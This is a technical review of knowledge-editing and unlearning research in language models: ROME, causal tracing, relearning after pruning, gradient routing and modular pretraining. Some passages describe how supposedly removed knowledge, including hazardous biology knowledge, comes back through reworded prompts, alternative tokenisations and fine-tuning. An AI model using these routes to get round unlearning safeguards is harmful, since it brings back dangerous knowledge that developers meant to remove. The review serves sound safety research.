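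To find k\*, ROME averages the subject's key over texts that begin with different random words. To find v\*, it searches for a value that makes "Paris" likely without much changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a". The new matrix is then

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes which directions ordinary keys use most. For any other key k, the edit shifts the layer's output by (v\* − Wk\*) × s(k), where

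s(k) = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

This share is 1 for the edited key and should be close to 0 for unrelated subjects. Suppose keys have two entries, ordinary text uses the first ten times as heavily as the second (C has 10 and 1 on its diagonal), and k\* is (1, 1). A subject with key (1, 0) then receives 9% of the change, and one with key (0, 1) receives 91%. Without C, each would receive half. ROME therefore puts most of the change where it will affect few other facts, but any subject whose key overlaps with k\* still receives some of it.

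ROME works well on single facts. In a test with 10,000 questions, GPT-2 XL gave the requested answer 22.2% of the time before editing and 99.8% after. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well.

### Finding a fact and changing it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found little relationship between causal tracing results and the success of edits in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, edits should work best in the layers where tracing gives the strongest result. The researchers edited 652 facts that GPT-J already completed correctly, each at several layers, and compared each edit's success with the tracing result for the same fact and layer. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers.

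The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. This comparison is a little unfair to tracing, because ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last. Most of the variation was probably the gap between the last layer and the rest, which left tracing little to explain. But tracing also added little for other editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact instead of replacing it. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

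Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers supply. Suppose five layers each add 2 points to the logit of "Seattle", for a lead of 10 over "Paris". An edit in a sixth layer that adds 15 points to "Paris" changes the answer, even though the five layers still contribute as before. If a different wording produces a key that receives only 60% of the edit, "Paris" gains only 9 points and "Seattle" is the answer again. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the edited layer held the fact, or that the fact has left the network.

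Later studies have found that the value of tracing varies with the prompt, the model and the editing method. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on how the prompt described it. These are individual examples, but such variation is a difficulty for a method that has to pick one layer. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing and editing in two models that generate text by filling in masked words. Across layers, tracing and editing results were closely correlated in LLaDA (0.98) but much less so in Dream (0.33). The high correlation in LLaDA doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, because tracing can match editing results on average and still fail to identify the best layer for a particular fact.

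*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that, in a version of Gemma 3 that handles images and text, using tracing to choose which layers to edit barely improved the success rate over always editing the last three (95.2% against 94.8%). Tracing had a larger advantage on a fine-grained test of generalisation (75.0 against 70.9), but scored lower on the matching test of whether edits leave other answers unchanged (17.4 against 19.8).

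None of these studies could check whether the tracing results were correct, because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built models so that they would know where certain facts were stored. They took models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and continued training them on ordinary text mixed with the personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5% of the weights they had made available. The text about a group could change only that group's weights. They then used existing unlearning methods to try to remove the details of three groups.

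The methods performed well when judged by the models' answers, but they mostly changed the wrong weights, and the details could be recovered. When Boglioni and colleagues directed a simple method to the right weights, it removed the details and made them hard to recover. Knowing where a fact is stored can therefore help a great deal, and Hase and colleagues' result is better read as showing a limitation of causal tracing. However, the models in *LACUNA* are an easy case because they learned the details to remove and the details to keep in separate weights, whereas in an ordinary network both may depend on the same weights.

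Other researchers have looked for better ways to choose which parts of a network to edit. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) combines tracing with tests that transplant weights between models, and reports that the MLP layers it selects are important for selectively removing a person's identity. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) proposes editing the layers that look up a fact instead of the later components that extract it for the answer. If an edit disables only the extraction, the fact is still in the residual stream, where another component could use it.

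### Several routes to one fact

A language model's tokeniser normally splits a sentence into tokens in one way, although other splits would spell the same characters. In *The Tokens Remember*, Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026) tested six editing and unlearning methods on five models and six datasets. They found that 38.6% of alternative splits brought back the answer from before the edit.

This failure can occur even if the model stores only one copy of the fact. A different split probably produces a different key, which receives less of the edit, while the unedited weights still recognise the subject. Baser and colleagues reduced the problem by including the failed splits in further edits, but these edits also changed more of the model's neighbouring knowledge. Ordinary fine-tuning suppressed the alternative splits more effectively than editing did, but its side effects were 5.2 times as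 large.

Removing an entity such as a famous actor poses a similar problem on a larger scale, because a model stores many facts about the person and many questions can retrieve them. Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models*, argue that editing each prompt separately produces changes that point in different directions and may partly conflict. The model then still gives the old answer to some questions but not to others. Their method collects facts about the entity, rewords them, and calculates the edits together, with a penalty that keeps the changes close to their average.

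They tested it on 100 entities, removing one at a time. The scores below measure how well each model still answered questions about the removed entity (lower is better) and about closely related subjects (higher is better).

| Method | Llama 3 8B, entity | Llama 3 8B, related | Llama 3.1 8B, entity | Llama 3.1 8B, related |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 79.6 | 90.7 | 67.9 | 79.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 58.1 | 84.1 | 62.4 | 79.5 |
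| EMMET | 29.0 | 79.9 | 36.8 | 74.8 |
| MEMIT | 26.6 | 76.4 | 31.9 | 72.2 |
| Consistency-aware editing | 15.9 | 72.2 | 19.8 | 64.7 |

Consistency-aware editing removed the most, but it also did the most damage to related knowledge. In Llama 3, it lowered the entity score by 3.4 points for each point lost on related subjects, compared with 4.7 for EMMET, an earlier editing method. Aligning the edits may therefore make them stronger without making them more selective. Questions designed to get around the edit also revealed more remaining knowledge (a score of 22.0) than direct questions did (7.4), and the method did relatively badly when a question didn't name the entity.

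In real models, it is hard to tell whether two related answers come from the same stored information. *Behemoth* (Iofinova and Alistarh, 2026) avoided this problem by training small language models from scratch on artificial facts. In one dataset, two facts about each subject always matched, so a model could have stored them as one. Editing the first fact with ROME always changed that fact, but changed the matching one only 90% of the time. Fine-tuning all the weights to make a model forget the first kind of fact left the second kind almost intact.

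In another dataset, one fact followed from two others, as a person's city might follow from their employer and the employer's location. Changing the employer almost never changed the city. A model of the same size could learn six independent facts about each of 120,000 subjects, but only about 80,000 subjects when the implied facts were added, which suggests that it stored the implied facts separately instead of deriving them.

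Each original fact had 400 possible values, or 8.6 bits, and each implied fact had 40, or 5.3 bits. If the model stored every implied fact separately, the number of subjects should fall to about 120,000 × 8.6 / (8.6 + 5.3), or 74,000. If it derived them, the number should barely fall, since the links between employers and locations take up very little space. The observed figure was much closer to 74,000. The repeated information is a form of redundancy that used up capacity, as expected from the coding argument. It also meant that editing the original fact left the implied fact unchanged.

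Editing every fact separately can remove a body of knowledge, but the side effects add up. In *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hossain and Kagal (2025) used ROME on a model that had learned about fictitious authors. They wanted it to forget a tenth of the dataset, so they made one edit for each question in that tenth, replacing every answer with "dummy". On those questions, the edited model was statistically similar to one that had never seen the material, but it scored 0.153 for general usefulness, compared with 0.614 for the other model. Since all the edits push towards the same word, 100 edits that each leak 1% of their effect to an unrelated subject could add up to one full edit of that subject.

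### Relearning after pruning

A concept can come back through further training as well as through self-repair. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, studied this in models trained to label the names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked every neuron by how much its average activation differed between place names and other words. They then pruned the top half by setting their weights to zero, and trained the model again.

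They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of names it finds. Across all types of names, F1 in DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, fell from 0.937 to 0.034 after pruning and recovered to 0.915 after two epochs, or passes through the training data. For place names alone, F1 in one run fell from 0.959 to 0.049 and recovered to 0.941.

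Lo and colleagues repeated the ranking after retraining to find out where the concept had gone. The table shows how the neurons in the top half of each ranking were distributed across DistilBERT's layers. The last column gives a rough estimate of how the neurons that survived pruning were distributed, given that all the layers started with the same number.

| Layer | Top-ranked neurons before pruning | Top-ranked neurons after retraining | Surviving neurons |
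|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.3% | 9.0% | 16.3% |
| 1 | 11.4% | 13.5% | 17.2% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 16.3% | 18.2% |
| 3 | 11.4% | 16.3% | 17.2% |
| 4 | 13.5% | 20.1% | 15.1% |
| 5 | 19.0% | 16.0% | 9.6% |
| 6 | 22.1% | 9.0% | 6.5% |

Layer 4 now has the largest share of top-ranked neurons mostly because more of its neurons survived pruning, which removed about three quarters of layer 6 but less than half of layer 4. Relative to the number of surviving neurons, top-ranked neurons are still most common in layers 4 to 6, especially layer 5. This weakens Lo and colleagues' conclusion that the concept moved from the last layers towards the middle.

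The results for DistilGPT2, a small version of GPT-2, are harder to interpret because two tables give different figures for the unpruned model. In the table for concept pruning, the last layer's share of the top-ranked neurons falls from 26% to 8%. In the table for random pruning, the unpruned model has only 7% of these neurons in that layer. Two columns may have been swapped, in which case the last layer gained neurons for place names, as it did in the full GPT-2, where its share rose from 0.8% to 11.2%.

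At first, one neuron in layer 5 of DistilBERT responded most to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After retraining it also responded to "Maltese" and "Malaysian", and at one stage to "Damascus". Lo and colleagues suggest that neurons with a related meaning were primed to take over the concept, and that they became polysemantic as a result.

They are cautious about this explanation, and some of their data is evidence against it. When they removed people's names instead, they compared the words that activated each neuron before and after. The average similarity was 0.21 in layer 4 and 0.04 in layer 6, far below the 0.5 they treat as a meaningful relationship.

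The larger question is whether the experiment removed a concept at all. Half of a network is not a targeted edit, and losing it would probably disrupt many abilities besides recognising place names. Pruning random neurons would show how much of the damage was specific, but Lo and colleagues report this comparison only for DistilGPT2. These are its F1 scores for all types of names:

| Stage | Place-name neurons pruned | Random neurons pruned |
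|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| 2 epochs of retraining | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| 4 epochs | 0.472 | 0.402 |
| 8 epochs | 0.507 | 0.453 |

Random pruning lowered DistilGPT2's score by 51%, while pruning the neurons ranked as most tied to place names lowered it by only 11%. Lo and colleagues explain the larger drop by saying that random neurons are unlikely to capture concepts the task needs, but pruning such neurons should cause a smaller drop. The ranking seems to have selected neurons that mattered less than average. The model may have had backups for them, or the ranking may have missed the neurons the model was using.

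An even simpler explanation for the recovery is that the model learned the concept again from the retraining data. Lo and colleagues retrained it on the same dataset as in the original training, and the English training set labels 7,140 place names. The model had needed only three epochs to learn the task originally, so recovering in two is not clearly faster than learning it afresh. DistilGPT2 even ended up better than before pruning, which suggests that its original training had stopped early and that further training would have helped an intact model too.

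### Whether unlearning removes knowledge

Many unlearning methods train a model to stop giving certain answers. Gradient ascent, for example, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make unwanted answers less likely. A model can satisfy this objective by losing the knowledge or by learning not to express it.

*LACUNA* is evidence that current unlearning methods often hide knowledge without removing it, and several other studies support this. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) recovered supposedly forgotten knowledge by changing only the prompt, with the weights fixed, so the knowledge must still have been in the model. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) retrained unlearned models on part of the forgotten material and found that forgotten facts outside the retraining data could also return.

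Failing to recover knowledge without retraining doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) describes models in which rounding the weights, which can undo a slight change, didn't bring back the lost material. Neither did any method that left the weights unchanged. The paper still classes this forgetting as reversible, because retraining can restore the material.

Suppression can also leave a fact deducible from other facts the model retains. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) uses the term "deep unlearning" for the stricter goal of making that deduction impossible. The implied facts in *Behemoth* show that simple edits fall far short of this goal.

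If redundancy protects knowledge from unlearning, facts with more connections to other facts should survive more often. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) found that this depends on the unlearning method. Before unlearning, models recalled well-connected facts more easily, with average correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. After training on substitute answers, the correlation weakened to between 0.16 and 0.33. After gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's other predictions, it became negative in all eight combinations of model and subject, ranging from −0.25 to −0.14.

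The proposed explanation is that well-connected facts share weights with many other facts in the material to be forgotten. Gradient ascent changes those shared weights repeatedly, so the connections that helped the model recall a fact also increase the damage to it.

### Telling the causes of return apart

A concept that returns after retraining may have survived in the network, either in a spare copy or because the edit only weakened the original. Related neurons may also have made the concept easier to relearn. Or the network may have learned it from the new data, as any network would.

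The most useful control is a model with the same design and training, except that it never learned the concept because the concept was filtered out of its training data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) sets out this comparison for unlearning. Researchers retrain the control and the model that unlearned the concept on data that don't contain it, and the concept should return only in a model where some of it survived. They can also retrain both models on the concept itself. A third network, trained without the concept or anything related to it, then shows how much the related neurons help with relearning.

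| Cause of return | Retraining without the concept | Retraining on the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving knowledge | Returns only in the edited model | Edited model learns faster than the control |
| Related neurons | Doesn't return | Edited model and control learn equally fast, and faster than the third network |
| New learning | Doesn't return | All three learn equally fast |

The causes can also combine, so the size of the differences in speed matters as well as their direction. To test whether arbitrary facts such as telephone numbers survived, researchers can retrain a model on some of them and test it on the others, because knowing one number doesn't help it guess another. This test doesn't work for a general concept, because a model that learns to recognise half of all place names will recognise many of the rest, whether or not any of its earlier knowledge survived.

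Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, ran much of this comparison in two-layer networks small enough that they could read the concepts directly from the weights. Each concept was a group of inputs that all had to be on. They removed one concept in three ways. The first was gradient ascent, and the second was subtracting a task vector, which is the change in weights that strengthens the concept. The third was training a new network to copy the old one using only data about the other concepts. The new network never learned the removed concept, so it can serve as the control.

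They then retrained each network for up to 60 epochs and recorded when it recognised the removed concept 80% of the time:

| Removal method | Median epochs, retrained on the concept | Runs that recovered when retrained only on other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 46% |
| Task vector | 10 | 83% |
| New network | 17 | 0% |

Both comparisons suggest that the knowledge survived the edits. The edited networks relearned the concept in about half the time the new network needed, and often recovered it from data that didn't include the concept. They could do this because gradient ascent and task vectors left their weights pointing in almost exactly the same direction as before, while the new network's weights were unrelated to the original's. The knowledge survived in the original neurons, so its return doesn't show that the network had a spare copy.

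Kodama and colleagues argue that retraining reverses the edit, because 91% to 100% of the change in the weights lay along the line of the original edit. This may be weaker evidence than it appears. All the inputs in a concept play the same role, so almost any training should change their weights by similar amounts and move them along that line. The measure also ignores whether the weights moved forwards or backwards.

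Nobody has run these controls on Lo and colleagues' pruned models. A first step would be to retrain a pruned DistilBERT on sentences without place names and then test it on places, alongside a copy with the same number of random neurons pruned. If place recognition returned, researchers could remove the neurons that now carry it and compare them with those that carried it before. In models where the edit only weakens the original neurons, researchers could disable those neurons after the concept returns. The concept would disappear again if retraining had revived those neurons, but not if another detector had taken over.

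## Training networks so that a concept can be removed

Someone removing a concept from a trained network has to find every place that holds it and may miss some. Developers who control the training can avoid this search by deciding in advance where the network will store the concept. Networks trained this way offer the most direct test of the supposed trade-off between robustness and ease of removal. If spare detectors make a network robust, a network that keeps a concept in one known place should be easier to damage.

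### Tying a concept to one dimension

Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, fix a chosen concept to a set direction during training. They used small autoencoders that turn a colour into a code of four or five numbers, scale the code to length 1, and rebuild the colour from it. The loss is

|x − y|² + λ₁ × separation + λ₂ × (1 − z · v)

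Here x is the original colour, y is the rebuilt one, z is the code, and v is the direction reserved for red. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the last two terms. The separation term is the average of (zᵢ · zⱼ)¹⁰⁰ over pairs of codes. A pair with a cosine similarity of 0.99 has a value of 0.37, but a pair at 0.9 has a value of 0.00003, so the term pushes apart only codes that nearly coincide.

The last term applies only to examples labelled as red, about 83 out of 96,064. It is zero when z equals v, and a code equal to v has nothing in any other dimension. The loss therefore discourages spare copies of red elsewhere in the code.

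To remove red, Fraser and Wielopolski set the weights into and out of its dimension to zero. In their first design, this raised the mean squared error by 0.33 for red but also by 0.34 for cyan. The network had probably stored cyan, the opposite of red, in the opposite direction along the same dimension. A second design added terms that push all colours away from red's dimension, so that only the labelled examples pull towards it. Removal then raised the error for red by 0.34 and left the six other test colours unchanged. Replacing red with a random colour would give an error of 0.33, so the output retained essentially no information about red.

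These figures come from a network chosen from 60 training runs, partly because the concept could be removed from it so selectively. Across the runs, the selectivity score averaged 0.86 out of a maximum of 1, with a standard deviation of 0.15.

Fraser and Wielopolski also expect removal to leave a trace. Suppose the code for a red input is (3, 0.1, 0, 0, 0) before scaling. Removal turns it into (0, 0.1, 0, 0, 0), which is about thirty times shorter, and the network then scales it to length 1. Anyone who can inspect the code before scaling could recognise red inputs by their short codes. It is an open question whether an attacker could use this to restore the concept.

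The main experiments use clean colours, so they don't show whether anchoring makes red more fragile. Anchoring should make it more fragile when neurons fail, because losing one dimension deletes an anchored concept but only weakens one that is spread out. In a transformer, the residual stream might also carry the concept around the anchored layer.

### Gradient routing

Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how a small change in the weight would affect the error. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the gradients by a mask that depends on the data. For example, the mask for text about viruses can be zero outside a chosen region of the network, so that this text changes only the weights in that region. The developer deletes the region after training.

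Cloud and colleagues tested this on a model with 28 million parameters, trained on children's stories. They wanted to remove what the model had learned from stories that mentioned trees, forests or woodland, which made up a fifth of the data. When every such story was labelled, a model trained without them resisted relearning best. Gradient routing did about as well as RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a trained model's activations on unwanted text. When some labels were missing, gradient routing did better than a model trained without the labelled stories, although it did worse on the other stories.

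The advantage with missing labels comes from what Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the region has learned useful features from labelled data, those features also reduce the error on similar unlabelled data, so training does little to make the rest of the network learn them. In one experiment, the researchers routed only the word "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream, but that dimension also became associated with "Oregon" and "Sacramento".

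Absorption suggests that a network will build a spare detector when the first is sometimes unavailable, since a spare otherwise brings little benefit. In DEMix, a rival method, one module handles the labelled stories and another handles everything else, so the two never work together. The second module therefore had to learn about trees from the unlabelled stories, and deleting the first module removed nothing unless every story had a label. Heavy dropout in a routed region might cause a similar problem, because the rest of the network would then benefit from its own detector.

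Cloud and colleagues also trained a model with 700 million parameters, routing 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so they had evidently become important for much more than virology. After 32 training steps on ordinary text and brief retraining on two virology documents, the loss was still 0.18 above its original value for virology, but only 0.03 above it for web text. The removal was therefore selective after this further training, but retraining on two documents is a weak test of whether someone could reverse it.

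### Later versions of gradient routing

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, also switch the reserved region off on some of the harmless data, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. After deleting the region, they retrained the model on a mixture of biology and other articles until its loss on biology matched that of an ordinary model:

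| Method | Retraining steps needed |
|---|---|
| RMU | 50 |
| Training without biology articles | 325 |
| Training without biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 350 |
| Gradient routing, as modified by Shilov and colleagues | 350 |

The modified method needed 5% to 6% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same loss on general topics. The resulting model relearned slowly, perhaps partly because it was slightly weaker. Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models stopped early at the same general loss, and found that its later relearning resembled that of the model trained without biology articles.

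They also measured how much knowledge ends up outside the region meant to hold it. In a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, they left 144 million tokens, a fifth of the Spanish text, unlabelled. After they deleted the Spanish region, the model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This share fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

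Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, give each restricted subject its own small module. They score a model by its compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. In a test on children's stories, their model scored 0.94 on the general material, compared with 0.96 for models trained on filtered data. On one removed topic, where a lower score is better, their model scored 0.61 and the models trained on filtered data scored 0.65.

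A larger test removed virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. When half of the data had no labels, the modular model scored 0.60 on removed subjects and the filtered models scored 0.85. The modular model's results stayed close to those of filtering at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

In these papers, "robust" removal means removal that resists retraining. Their main experiments don't test resistance to noisy inputs or failing neurons, so the drawbacks they report are extra computation and worse general performance. A removable concept may not have to be fragile, because a reserved region could hold several copies of it, and deleting the region would remove them all. In the earlier illustration with several detectors, an editor who knew where they all were would always succeed, and the concept would survive random damage just as often as before.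 The supposed trade-off between surviving damage and being removable therefore depends on the editor having to search for the copies.

### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

Gradient routing has to start at the beginning of training, so it can't be used on existing models. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) adapt the idea to mixture-of-experts models that have already been trained. Each layer contains many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Jin and colleagues add eight experts per layer and train them on hazardous text, while training the original experts only on general text. They then delete the new experts and apply a light version of RMU to the remaining model.

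They measured hazardous biology knowledge with a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. Qwen3.5, a model with 35 billion parameters, scored 83.2% originally and 32.4% after the whole procedure. Putting the new experts back raised the score to 80.8%, so those experts held the knowledge. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 82.4% to 77.2%, with much of the loss in biology and health.

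In another model, Intern-S2, the older parts of the network also kept much of the knowledge. Deleting the new experts lowered the biology score only from 79.4% to 64.3%, which left 72% of the accuracy above guessing. Deleting the same number of original experts at random left the score at 78.9%, so the new experts did matter. The RMU step then brought the score down to 29.6%.

Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of general instructions, leaving out life-science material:

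| Model and method | Biology score before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, removable experts | 32.4% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3.5, RMU alone | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| Intern-S2, removable experts | 29.6% | 55.0% |
| Intern-S2, RMU alone | 37.4% | 82.0% |

The comparison favours removable experts because Jin and colleagues reattached them for the fine-tuning and deleted them afterwards, so the experts could absorb any hazardous knowledge that came back. Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have those experts. The table therefore shows what a developer can achieve before release, but not how well the removal would withstand fine-tuning by others.

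### Leaving the material out or starting again

Developers can avoid having to locate a concept by filtering the relevant material out of the training data. Shilov and colleagues' retraining results show how well this works compared with RMU. Roland and colleagues found that filtering works better at larger scales, because a growing share of what an ordinary model learns about a subject can't be learned from other text.

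Filtering requires a separate training run for each version of a model. Roland and colleagues needed five runs to produce five combinations of subjects by filtering, but only one with their modular model. Filtering also depends on finding the right documents. Shilov and colleagues cite a filter by O'Brien and colleagues that catches 98% of hazardous biology documents, but 56% of what it removes is harmless, and it discards more than 8% of the training data. A filtered model can still use dangerous information in its prompt.

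Another approach is to train a fresh network on the outputs of an unlearned one, a form of distillation. The new network starts from random weights, so knowledge that remains in the old network but doesn't affect its outputs has no obvious way to reach it. Kodama and colleagues' experiment with two-layer networks gives some support for this, although they trained the new network to copy the original network, not an unlearned one, on data about other concepts. The new network never recovered the missing concept when they retrained it on other concepts, whereas the edited networks often did.

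Distillation requires another training run and computation to produce the old network's outputs. It also passes on any information about the concept that remains in those outputs. Suppose unlearning lowers the old network's probability of a forbidden answer from 90% to 5%, but a model that had never seen the fact would give it 1%. A new network trained to copy the old network's outputs will also learn to give the forbidden answer too high a probability.

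Filtering and distillation do not require a less redundant network. The network never learns the unwanted concept, so it can store everything it does learn in any number of places.

### Pruning before unlearning

If spare capacity helps a concept survive, removing some of that capacity should make forgetting easier. Jia, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning* (2023), using ResNet18 with CIFAR10. They set the smallest 95% of the weights to zero, then tried to make the network forget one of the ten classes. The table shows how often the network then misclassified training images from that class. A network retrained without the class misclassifies all of them.

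| Unlearning method | Ordinary network | Pruned network |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the other classes | 22.5% | 73.6% |
| Adding noise to the weights (Fisher forgetting) | 79.9% | 94.8% |
| Estimating and subtracting the class's influence on the weights | 87.8% | 99.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 93.1% | 98.1% |

Pruning helped fine-tuning the most, and the network's accuracy on new images of the other classes stayed at 94.3%. The benefit was smaller when the network had to forget a random tenth of the images instead of a class. In that case, the aim is to match the error rate of a network retrained without those images, and pruning narrowed the gap for fine-tuning from 1.4 percentage points to 0.8.

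The improvement could come from losing spare detectors or from having fewer weights. With fewer weights, training on the other classes has to reuse more of the weights that held the forgotten class. But sparsity alone isn't enough, since iterative pruning, which alternates between pruning and training, brought no benefit. Jia and colleagues attribute this to its heavier reliance on the training data, including the data to be forgotten. *The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning* (2025) likewise finds that deleted data affect which weights survive pruning, and proposes a way to correct for this.

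The 2025 paper also warns against judging forgetting by membership inference, which estimates whether an image was in the training data, because small changes in the amount of deleted data could produce arbitrary results. Jia and colleagues use this test as one of their measures, though the error rates in the table don't depend on it. They don't measure the speed of relearning or resistance to noise, so their measures cover only one side of the trade-off.

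### Monosemantic features and noise

A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to only one concept. *Beyond Interpretability* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that monosemantic features make networks more robust. This seems to contradict the claim that polysemantic neurons make networks more robust by providing spare detectors.

They trained a version of ResNet18 without labels on ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes of photographs. They obtained more monosemantic features either by forcing the network's outputs to be non-negative during training or by adding a sparse autoencoder afterwards. They then froze the features and trained a linear classifier on them, giving it wrong labels for some images:

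| Features | Accuracy, correct labels | Accuracy, 90% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.8% | 34.4% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 66.2% | 45.9% |
| Non-negative outputs | 66.7% | 48.1% |

Unlike damage to a network, wrong labels mislead the classifier while it learns but leave the features intact. The improvement therefore shows that monosemantic features help a classifier avoid learning from wrong labels, but it gives little evidence about whether spare detectors protect a signal.

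Zhang and colleagues also tested changes to images that were not adversarial attacks. They trained classifiers on clean images with correct labels, then added random noise to the test images. Monosemantic features again gave higher accuracy, and their advantage grew with the noise. These features also did better on sketches and stylised pictures.

Zhang and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation based on two features, x₁ and x₂, and one dimension. The dimension holds either x₁ alone or x₁ − x₂, and a classifier has to decide which feature is larger. They score each arrangement by the gap between the two classes' average activations, divided by the product of the classes' standard deviations. x₁ − x₂ scores higher when all the labels are correct, but x₁ alone scores higher when at least a quarter of them are wrong.

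This reversal depends on the units of the score. Doubling every activation doubles the gap but quadruples the product of the standard deviations, so the score halves even though a linear classifier would do just as well. Dividing by the square root of the product avoids this. In the paper's example, the shared dimension then scores 2.76 and x₁ alone scores 1.59 when the labels are correct. When a quarter of the labels are wrong, the scores are 0.88 and 0.65. The shared dimension scores higher at every rate of wrong labels below one half, so the theory doesn't explain the experimental results.

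The experiments also didn't hold redundancy fixed. Both methods may have increased it, since a network with 2,048 outputs and 100 classes has room for about 20 monosemantic neurons per class. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how many neurons represented each class, or how many of them the network could lose and still recognize the class. Both methods also make the features sparser, which could help a classifier by itself. The results are evidence against the idea that robustness requires polysemantic neurons, but they don't show that a network can be robust without redundant neurons.

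### Varying redundancy alone

None of these studies varies only the number of detectors for a concept and then measures both robustness and ease of removal. Gradient routing could make this experiment possible.

Researchers could train networks with four reserved modules of equal size and route one concept, such as virology, to one, two or four of them. The remaining modules would hold unrelated subjects. When several modules share the concept, the researchers would have to leave only one of them on, chosen at random, during training on virology texts. Otherwise absorption might leave the concept in a single module, or divide it into parts that only work together. They would apply the same amount of switching to the other subjects in every network, so that the networks' exposure to dropout differed as little as possible. They would also match the networks' width, accuracy on virology and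 degree of superposition, and confirm by ablation that each module assigned to virology could support the concept without the others.

To measure robustness, they would silence random neurons, add noise to the input and run adversarial attacks, without training a new probe or changing the weights. To measure removal, they would give two editors the same amount of computation but tell only one of them where the modules are. They would then retrain each edited network on unrelated text and compare it with a network that never learned virology.

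If the trade-off is real, extra modules should help the concept survive damage and make it harder to remove for an editor who has to search for the modules. An editor who knows where they are should succeed about equally often with one module or four, unless the concept has spread to the rest of the network. Extra modules might protect against silenced neurons but not against noisy inputs, since all the modules receive the same input.
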